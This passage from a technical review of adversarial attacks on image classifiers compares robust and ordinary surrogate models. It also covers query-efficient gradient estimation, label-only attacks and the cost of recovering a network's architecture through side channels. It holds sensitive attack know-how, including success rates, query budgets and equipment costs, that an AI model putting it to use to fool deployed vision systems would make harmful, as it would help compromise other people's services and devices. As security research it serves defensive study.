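Surrogates whose training matched the target's did better on average in every case. Their advantage against ordinary targets was 49.20 points on CIFAR-10 and 25.05 on ImageNet. Against robust targets, it was 4.61 on CIFAR-10 and 1.71 on ImageNet. These figures are conservative because each compares the ordinary surrogates with whichever robust surrogate makes the difference smallest.

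The averages include some weak attacks. VNI-FGSM, one of the stronger ones, raised the error rate of robust CIFAR-10 targets by 3.4 points with ordinary surrogates and by 17.2 points with the median robust surrogate. Among robust surrogates, the degree of robustness seemed to matter little, since it did not strongly correlate with transfer for any of the nine attacks in a further test with ten robust CIFAR-10 surrogates.

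LGV is an exception. With the best robust surrogate, it added 89.5 points to the error rate of ordinary CIFAR-10 targets, almost as many as with ordinary surrogates (92.5). LGV trains the surrogate further at a high learning rate before attacking, and Fenaux and colleagues suspect that this removes the surrogate's robustness. If so, someone who has only a robust copy of an architecture can turn it into a useful surrogate for an ordinary target.

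Fenaux and colleagues did not keep the architecture fixed, so architectural differences could have affected their comparison. Djilani and colleagues kept it fixed for most of their attacks, using an ordinary and a robust WideResNet-101-2 as surrogates. Across all their attacks, ordinary surrogates did 35.19 points better than robust ones against an ordinary ResNet-50, but 6.42 points worse against robust targets. The choice of architectures is therefore unlikely to explain the pattern.

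### Should a defender hide whether its model is robust?

If attackers benefit from matching the target's training, a defender might benefit from keeping it secret. Fenaux and colleagues treat this as a game in which the attacker chooses an ordinary or robust surrogate and the defender chooses an ordinary or robust target. For VNI-FGSM on ImageNet, the target's error rates are:

| Surrogate | Ordinary target | Robust target |
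|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 58.16% | 30.01% |
| Robust | 34.84% | 36.41% |

A defender who has to announce the choice should use the robust model. The attacker then uses a robust surrogate, and the error rate is 36.41%. A defender who can keep the choice secret does slightly better by sometimes using the ordinary model, against which the robust surrogate works less well. Let q be the probability of using it. The best q makes both surrogates equally good for the attacker:

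58.16q + 30.01(1 − q) = 34.84q + 36.41(1 − q)

This gives q ≈ 0.215 and an error rate of 36.07%, which is 0.34 points lower than if the defender announced its choice. Fenaux and colleagues repeated the calculation for all nine attacks on both datasets. Announcing the choice raised the error rate by between 0.02 and 1.04 points in 11 of the 18 cases and made no difference in the other seven. When the attacker could also choose the attack, announcing made no difference on CIFAR-10 and raised the error rate by 0.18 points on ImageNet.

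The game is compatible with Kerckhoffs's principle, the basis of the usual objection to security that rests on secrecy. This principle from cryptography holds that a system should stay secure even if the enemy knows everything about it except the key. The defender could publish q and lose nothing, provided the attacker cannot tell which model will process a given image. The 0.34 points measure the value of this unpredictable choice, which plays the role of the key, rather than the value of hiding the policy, because the rules require an open defender to commit to a single model.

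Mixing models also has practical drawbacks. If the service chooses a model separately for each request, an attacker who can resubmit the same image will reach the ordinary model after about five tries on average. If it chooses only once, there is a 21.5% chance that it chooses the ordinary model and has no defence. Fenaux and colleagues suggest that mixing several kinds of defence might work better. Those defences would need different weaknesses, and Wang, Zheng and colleagues warn that switching at random between defences may fail because defences of the same kind tend to share weaknesses.

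It would also be hard to hide whether a model is ordinary or robust from anyone who can query it. On CIFAR-10, VNI-FGSM examples made with ordinary surrogates caused errors 85.6% of the time on ordinary targets and 15.7% of the time on robust ones. If the results of separate queries were independent, an attacker could send three such images, guess that the model is ordinary if at least two cause errors, and be right about 94% of the time.

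Secrecy about training helps much more against an attacker who never considers that the model might be robust. Fenaux and colleagues calculate that restricting the attacker to ordinary surrogates lowers the expected error rate by 12.58 points on CIFAR-10 and 4.22 on ImageNet. A defender may reasonably keep its training method secret but should not rely on this for protection, since attackers can easily try a robust surrogate.

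### Why one study prefers robust surrogates for every target

*Defense That Attacks* found that robust surrogates worked better against both kinds of target. Its authors adversarially trained 36 architectures, and compared them with ordinary versions of the same networks. For the transfer test, they attacked eight large targets, each in both versions, from four small surrogates: DenseNet-121, EfficientNet-B0, MobileNetV2 and ViT-Tiny. The targets' average accuracy on 2,000 ImageNet images was:

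| Images | Ordinary targets | Robust targets |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 78.3% | 64.3% |
| Attacked from ordinary surrogates | 32.9% | 48.1% |
| Attacked from robust surrogates | 26.6% | 13.2% |

This agrees with the other studies on robust targets but not on ordinary ones. Against ordinary targets, robust surrogates did 6 points better here but much worse in the tests by Fenaux and colleagues and by Djilani and colleagues.

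The studies' attacks allowed changes of very different sizes. The robust networks in *Defense That Attacks* were trained to resist changes of only up to 2/255, but the attack allowed up to 16/255. The other two studies allowed up to 4/255 on ImageNet, the same limit RobustBench uses to rank its ImageNet models.

Zhang and colleagues provide evidence that the attack budget matters. They used PGD on ordinary and adversarially trained surrogates to attack four other networks trained on ImageNette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet. The average success rates were:

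| Attack budget | Ordinary surrogate | Adversarially trained surrogate |
|---|---|---|
| 4/255 | 11.3% | 16.6% |
| 8/255 | 27.1% | 58.1% |
| 16/255 | 59.1% | 97.1% |

The advantage of adversarial training grew from 5 points to 38. Zhang and colleagues also found that, as the attack budget increased, success correlated more strongly with the surrogate's smoothness and less with gradient alignment. This fits the earlier point that curvature matters more at larger budgets.

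The vision encoders, which share an architecture, show the same effect. At a perturbation budget of 4/255, attacks from the robust encoders succeeded against the ordinary CLIP encoder at most 2.4% of the time. At 16/255, they succeeded 28% to 31% of the time, not far below the white-box rate of 39.6%. Attacks from the ordinary encoder succeeded against the robust ones at most 0.8% of the time at either budget.

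The strength of the surrogate's adversarial training also matters. On CIFAR-10, with an attack budget of 8/255, the adversarially trained surrogates of Zhang and colleagues did about 6 points better than ordinary ones against ordinary targets. With the same dataset and budget, the robust surrogates that Fenaux and colleagues took from RobustBench did at least 49 points worse than ordinary ones. The two studies used different attacks and architectures, but a gap this large is consistent with the finding that mild robustness helps and strong robustness hurts.

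The results therefore seem consistent. Robust surrogates are better for robust targets in all these studies. For ordinary targets, they are better when their training was mild and the attack budget is large. The choice of attack may matter too, because *Defense That Attacks* used only MIG for its main comparison and reports that MIG transfers much better than PGD. MIG averages gradients over progressively brighter copies of the image, starting from black.

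### What a recovered architecture is worth

The detailed results in *Defense That Attacks* make it possible to compare the value of knowing the architecture family with that of knowing the training. Three of the robust targets had a clear relative among the surrogates. Their accuracy under attack was as follows, where lower means a better attack:

| Robust target | Ordinary surrogate, same family | Best ordinary surrogate from another family | Robust surrogate, same family | Best robust surrogate from another family |
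|---|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet-201 | 46.6% | 43.5% | 6.9% | 7.4% |
| EfficientNet-B7 | 43.1% | 48.2% | 6.4% | 11.8% |
| ViT-Base | 48.3% | 53.1% | 6.9% | 16.8% |

Among surrogates from the target's family, replacing the ordinary model with a robust one lowered the target's accuracy by 37 to 41 points, while knowing the family lowered it by at most 10. Even the best robust surrogate from a wrong family lowered accuracy by at least 31 points more than the ordinary surrogate from the right family.

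Knowing the target's family also helps more when the surrogate was trained the same way as the target. For the ordinary versions of these three targets, an ordinary surrogate from the right family lowered accuracy by 9 points more, on average, than the best one from another family. With robust surrogates, the right family lowered accuracy by 2 points less than the best alternative. These results cover only three families at a large budget. The right-family surrogates also didn't share the targets' exact architectures, so an exact match might help more.

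Matching the target's architecture exactly may help considerably against a robust target when the attacker also trains the surrogate robustly. The independently trained copy that Mądry and colleagues used against their robust CIFAR-10 network added 62% as many errors as the white-box attack. That is about three times the normalised rates for attacks on the robust ResNet-50 from surrogates with other architectures. The datasets and budgets differ, so the comparison is rough.

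An attacker who doesn't know how the target was trained can't be sure how much knowing its architecture will help. The large gains in earlier sections come from experiments in which the surrogate and the target both had ordinary training. When the target is robust and the budget is small, an ordinarily trained surrogate with the right architecture may be nearly useless. An attacker who can send the target a few queries can probably find out whether it is robust. One who can't could train the recovered architecture both ways and attack the two surrogates jointly, but none of these studies tested that.

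## What a better surrogate saves in queries, equipment and computation

An attacker who can query the target does not have to rely on transfer alone. They can use the surrogate's gradient as a first guess at the target's gradient, then refine it using the target's answers. A better guess means fewer queries, which matters when the target's owner charges for queries, limits them or watches for suspicious ones. In one experiment on a vision transformer, an attack guided by another transformer needed about half as many queries as one guided by a ResNet-50. Both surrogates were public models, so the comparison leaves out the queries, equipment and computation needed to learn a secret architecture, which can exceed the savings.

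### Estimating a gradient from scores

Some targets return a score for every class, such as a probability, which lets the attacker compute the target's loss L for any input. After sending the image x, the attacker sends it again with a tiny step σ in some direction u, where u has length 1. The change in the loss gives the slope in that direction:

(L(x + σu) − L(x)) / σ ≈ u · ∇ₓL

Repeating this for every pixel value would give the whole gradient, but a 224-by-224 colour image has 150,528 pixel values. Query attacks usually measure the slope along a few random directions instead, weight each direction by its slope, and use the sum in place of the gradient in PGD.

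Cheng, Dong and colleagues (2019) improved on this in *Improving Black-box Adversarial Attacks with a Transfer-based Prior* by biasing random directions towards the surrogate's gradient. They use a few extra queries to estimate how well that gradient aligns with the target's, and strengthen the bias when the alignment is better. With 50 queries per step on a 224-by-224 image, their formula uses the surrogate's gradient alone once the alignment exceeds about 0.026, which saves the attacker all 50 queries.

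The attacks targeted three ImageNet classifiers, with a ResNet-152 as the surrogate. The table shows the average number of queries per successful untargeted attack. In the coarse search, neighbouring pixels change together, which leaves only 7,500 values to explore. At least 97% of attacks succeeded in every case.

| Target | Random directions | With surrogate | Coarse search | Coarse search with surrogate |
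|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception-v3 | 1,309 | 745 | 910 | 649 |
| VGG-16 | 749 | 331 | 372 | 250 |
| ResNet-50 | 673 | 265 | 429 | 232 |

The surrogate reduced the number of queries by 43% for Inception-v3, 56% for VGG-16 and 61% for ResNet-50, the only target from the surrogate's own family. With the coarse search, a better query attack that left fewer queries to eliminate, the reductions were 29%, 33% and 46%. ResNet-50 had the largest reduction both times, which fits the idea that related models make better surrogates, but one surrogate and three targets are too few to establish it.

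### What alignment is worth in queries

Let g be the target's gradient, scaled to length 1, and suppose the attacker measures the slope along k random directions u₁, …, u_k at right angles to one another. The best estimate of g from these measurements is its projection onto the k directions. The squared cosine between this projection and g is

(u₁ · g)² + (u₂ · g)² + … + (u_k · g)²

If the attacker measured all d possible directions, these squares would add up to 1. On average no random direction is better than another, so each contributes 1/d, and k of them give an expected squared alignment of k/d. The alignment is therefore about √(k/d), and a surrogate with alignment c is worth about

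k = dc²

queries. For a 224-by-224 colour image, an alignment of 0.1 is worth about 1,505 queries, and an alignment of 0.2 about 6,021.

Cheng, Wu and Zhu (2021), in *On the Convergence of Prior-Guided Zeroth-Order Optimization Algorithms*, prove the k/d result and extend it to an attacker who measures the slope along the surrogate's gradient as well as k random directions. The expected squared alignment is then

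c² + (1 − c²) · k / (d − 1)

With a surrogate at 0.1, reaching an alignment of 0.2 takes about 4,560 queries instead of 6,021.

The number of queries a surrogate saves grows with the square of its alignment, so the same improvement saves more when the surrogate is already good. Raising the alignment from 0 to 0.1 saves 1,505 queries, and raising it from 0.1 to 0.2 saves another 4,516. If the right architecture doubled a surrogate's alignment, it would quadruple the number of queries saved.

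The calculation assumes that the loss is nearly linear over the tiny step σ, that the target returns scores precise enough to show the difference, and that the attacker doesn't know which random directions are promising. It also estimates the surrogate's value at only one point, but in the experiments on Inception-v3, the surrogate's gradient became less useful as the attack moved away from the original image.

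### Why efficient attacks need fewer queries

The average attack on ResNet-50 took 673 queries without a surrogate, fewer than the 1,505 needed to estimate a single gradient with an alignment of 0.1. One reason is that an attack can succeed with a much less accurate estimate. The experiment allowed a perturbation of length up to 12.3 on a 224-by-224 image, equivalent to changing every pixel value by about 8/255. If a white-box attack on some image needed a length of only 0.3, an alignment of 0.3/12.3, or about 0.024, would be enough to first order, and reaching it would take only 90 queries.

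The coarse search also makes each query more informative. Suppose the 7,500 coarse directions contain a quarter of the gradient's squared length. Then k queries give a squared alignment of 0.25k/7,500, and reaching an alignment of 0.1, or 0.01 squared, takes 300 queries instead of 1,505.

An attacker can also take a step before the gradient estimate is accurate. For smooth convex functions, Cheng, Wu and Zhu show that the guaranteed progress of a step grows with the squared alignment between the estimate and the true gradient, so many rough steps achieve about as much as a few precise ones for the same total number of queries. A network's loss is not convex, but attacks that take rough steps work well in practice. The formula dc² is therefore better for comparing surrogates than for predicting how many queries an attacker will save on each image.

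### When the target returns only a label

A tiny change to an image rarely alters the target's top label, so an attacker who sees only labels cannot measure the slope of the loss. Label-only attacks instead work at the boundary where the label changes. In *Boosting Ray Search Procedure of Hard-label Attacks with Transfer-based Priors* (Ma, Xu and colleagues, 2025), the attacker picks a direction from the original image and uses binary search to find the distance to the boundary, which takes several queries. One more query shows whether tilting the direction slightly brings the boundary closer, though not by how much.

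Ma and colleagues prove that when the attacker has only these yes-or-no answers, k random directions give an expected squared alignment of about 2k/(πd). Reaching the same alignment therefore takes π/2 times as many queries. An alignment of 0.1 takes about 2,360 queries instead of 1,505, plus those for the binary searches. This alignment is with the gradient of the distance to the boundary, so it may differ from the alignment that governs ordinary transfer.

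A surrogate can help a label-only attack by guiding each step and by providing a starting point, and the starting point can matter more. When Ma and colleagues attacked a ResNet-101 using a ResNet-50 surrogate and a perturbation budget of 12.3, guidance alone gave a success rate of 42.0% after 1,000 queries. Also starting from a PGD example made on the surrogate raised the rate to 94.6%. After 3,000 queries the two versions were almost equal, at 96.2% and 96.9%.

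Park, Miller and McLaughlin (2024), in *Hard-label based Small Query Black-box Adversarial Attack*, also used a surrogate in both ways. Their attack starts from a one-step example, follows the surrogate's gradients until they stop helping, and then switches to random directions. They compared it with four earlier label-only attacks, one of which also used a surrogate. Perturbations could be up to a tenth of the length of the image itself. The table compares the best earlier attack with the new one, using the better of two surrogates for each target:

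| Target | Surrogate | 100 queries | 250 queries | 1,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 (CIFAR-10) | MobileNet-V2 | 8.5% → 38.4% | 10.5% → 52.1% | 60.5% → 82.0% |
| MobileNet-V2 (CIFAR-10) | ResNet-18 | 26.8% → 72.0% | 32.0% → 83.6% | 85.6% → 97.6% |
| EfficientNet-b3 (ImageNet) | ResNet-18 | 5.5% → 33.8% | 7.5% → 38.2% | 24.6% → 55.2% |
| VGG-16 (ImageNet) | ResNet-18 | 11.4% → 65.5% | 13.6% → 69.2% | 40.8% → 80.9% |

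Park and colleagues describe the gain at 100 and 250 queries as about fivefold. That is accurate for three of the targets, but the gain was closer to threefold on MobileNet-V2, where the earlier attacks already did better. By 1,000 queries, the new attack was at most 2.2 times as successful as the earlier ones. It had almost no advantage against an adversarially trained ResNet-18, with 22.5% success against 22.1%, probably because its surrogate was trained normally.

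None of these surrogates shared the target's architecture. The results show that a surrogate helps when queries are scarce, but they don't show how much more a matching one would help.

### Changing the surrogate's architecture

The experiments by Ma and colleagues come closer to answering that question, because they used different surrogates on the same targets and counted the queries. ConViT is a vision transformer whose attention can imitate a convolution. The table shows the average length of the perturbation after 2,000 label-only queries, with no PGD starting point, so lower is better:

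| Target | No surrogate | ResNet-50 surrogate | ConViT surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT | 25.3 | 22.7 | 11.7 |
| GC ViT, another vision transformer | 35.8 | 29.1 | 19.0 |
| CLIP with a large ViT | 49.4 | 27.4 | 21.3 |

ConViT was the better surrogate for all three transformers. Against ViT, the attack reduced the average length to 5.23 in 5,000 queries with ConViT, but needed 10,000 queries to reach 5.20 with ResNet-50. With no surrogate, it reached 4.57 after 10,000 queries, so by then using ResNet-50 made the result slightly worse.

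Using ResNet-50 as the surrogate shortened the perturbations against ResNet-101, a model from the same family, by two thirds after 2,000 queries, from 21.2 to 7.1. Against ViT, it shortened them by only a tenth. This suggests that the match between surrogate and target matters, not only the surrogate's quality. But ConViT may also be a better surrogate in general, and attacking ResNet-101 with ConViT alone would help to check this. The two surrogates may also have been trained differently, and neither had exactly the same layers as any of these targets.

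Adding surrogates again partly made up for not knowing the architecture. Against CLIP, 2,000 queries gave a success rate of 15.2% with no surrogate, 34.9% with ResNet-50, 43.3% with ConViT, 50.1% with both and 63.0% with five surrogates. So an attacker who doesn't know the architecture can do better with ResNet-50 and ConViT together than one who correctly picks ConViT and uses it alone.

With enough queries, the benefit can disappear. In targeted attacks on GC ViT, using the two surrogates together raised the success rate after 5,000 queries from 8.5% to 24.7%. After 20,000 queries, the success rate was 60.7% with them and 61.2% without. An attacker who can make 20,000 queries per image has little reason to look for a better surrogate for this target.

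### Surrogates trained on leaked features

Some devices run only the first layers of a network and send the result to a server that runs the rest. *Exploiting Edge Features for Transferable Adversarial Attacks in Distributed Machine Learning* (Rossolini, Brau and colleagues, 2025) considers an attacker who intercepts these intermediate features. The attacker works out their dimensions from statistical patterns, then trains a surrogate to reproduce both the features and the target's final scores.

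The surrogate was always a VGG-16, trained on 5,000 CIFAR-10 images that had passed through the target. The table shows the results of GFCS, a score-based attack guided by the surrogate, with perturbations of length 1.0 or less and at most 100 queries. The query counts are averages over successful attacks.

| Target | Success without features | Success with features | Queries without features | Queries with features |
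|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-56 | 69.6% | 96.7% | 25.2 | 10.8 |
| MobileNetV2 | 70.7% | 89.1% | 21.7 | 9.8 |
| VGG-16 | 63.4% | 89.2% | 22.0 | 13.2 |

(The paper's introduction gives the ResNet-56 figures as 69% and 96%.) Each rate seems to come from only about 92 images, judging by the fractions, but gains of 18 to 27 points are still too large to be due to chance.

These gains also do not measure the value of knowing the architecture, because the features depend on the target's weights as well as its layers, and the surrogate kept its basic VGG-16 design throughout. Without the features, the VGG-16 surrogate did worst against the VGG-16 target. There is therefore no sign that matching the architectures helped, but the sample is too small to conclude that it hurt, and VGG-16 may just be harder to fool.

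Collecting the features may also require queries. Training a surrogate only on correct labels required no contact with the target, and attacks using it succeeded 67.4% of the time against ResNet-56, with an average of 23.3 queries. Adding the features reduced the average to 9.3. If the attacker had to submit all 5,000 training images to collect the features, saving 14 queries per successful attack would offset those submissions after about 357 successful attacks. The higher success rate could make the extra queries worthwhile sooner, and an attacker who eavesdrops on other people's queries might collect the features without submitting any.

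### The cost of recovering a secret architecture

The power-cable attack needs little equipment. *Can one hear the shape of a neural network?* used a $3 sensor, whereas some earlier work used industrial probes costing over $1,500. It also used a separate card to digitise the signal and a GPU of the same model as the target's. The attacker can practise without the victim's own GPU. When trained on one GTX-1080 and tested on another, the method still labelled 94.5% of the signal correctly. The main difficulty is getting the sensor right next to the cable.

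TPUXtract, which Kurian and three colleagues developed at North Carolina State University, is much more expensive. According to Dark Reading's *With 'TPUXtract,' Attackers Can Steal Orgs' AI Models*, it used many thousands of dollars' worth of equipment, including a probe station with a motorised table, an oscilloscope and a device for aligning the recordings. The researchers removed obstructions such as the cooling fan and placed the probe directly on a Google Edge TPU, a chip that runs neural networks in small devices. They recovered the settings of convolutional networks with 99.91% accuracy.

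The method saves computation by working through the network one layer at a time. The researchers estimated that each layer has 5,528 possible configurations. Testing every combination for a 28-layer network would take 5,528²⁸ trials, whereas testing one layer after another takes at most 28 × 5,528, or about 155,000. For their largest network, with 242 layers, the maximum is about 1.3 million. Kurian told Dark Reading that recreating a network takes less than a day and that a competing company could afford it.

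TPUXtract recovers a model's architecture but not its weights, although Dark Reading writes that an attacker could recreate the entire model. For a transfer attack, the attacker would still have to obtain data and train a surrogate. Obtaining the data may be harder than training, because a surrogate with the same architecture can be much weaker when it has little training data, as in *DeepSteal*.

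An attacker who guesses the architecture also needs data and training, so using the correct architecture is a disadvantage here only if it requires more of them. It often will for a custom design, because an attacker who guesses can download a trained ResNet if the target's task is common. Using a surrogate during a query attack also takes computing time. Ma and colleagues ran a label-only attack with 10,000 queries on a ResNet-101, using one graphics processor. It took 112 seconds per image without a surrogate and 342 seconds with one, though the guided attack could have stopped much earlier.

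The money saved on queries may be small compared with the price of the equipment. If a service charged $1 per 1,000 queries, an attacker who needed 5,000 fewer queries per image would save $5 on each, and would have to attack 300 images to recover the price of a $1,500 probe. Recovering the architecture makes more sense when the attacker cannot send many queries at any price, for instance because the service blocks accounts that submit long runs of near-identical images.

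### Public architectures and identical devices

Many developers use a standard architecture and say so, so the attacker needs no queries to learn it. Even if they don't, an attacker can sometimes identify a modified public model with a few hundred queries, as Maho and colleagues showed. If that led to a much better surrogate, the attacker would recover those queries almost immediately, because guided attacks can save thousands of queries per image. Rossolini and colleagues doubt that attackers can usually find a public model close to the target, particularly in industrial systems, where neither the architecture nor the data may be public. Knowing the architecture of such a system would help the attacker more, but it is also harder to learn.

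Recovering an architecture can also be worthwhile when it is expensive if many devices run the same network, as in Hu and colleagues' example of cars. Equipment that costs $10,000 comes to ten cents per device if it leads to attacks on 100,000 of them.

But an attacker who owns such a device may not need to know its architecture. If the device accepts any image and displays its output, the attacker can run a query attack on it without fees, limits or monitoring. At 30 images per second, 10,000 queries take less than six minutes. The resulting image should fool every device with the same weights and preprocessing. Knowing the architecture is more useful when the device doesn't display its outputs, as might be the case with a car's computer that only uses the labels internally.
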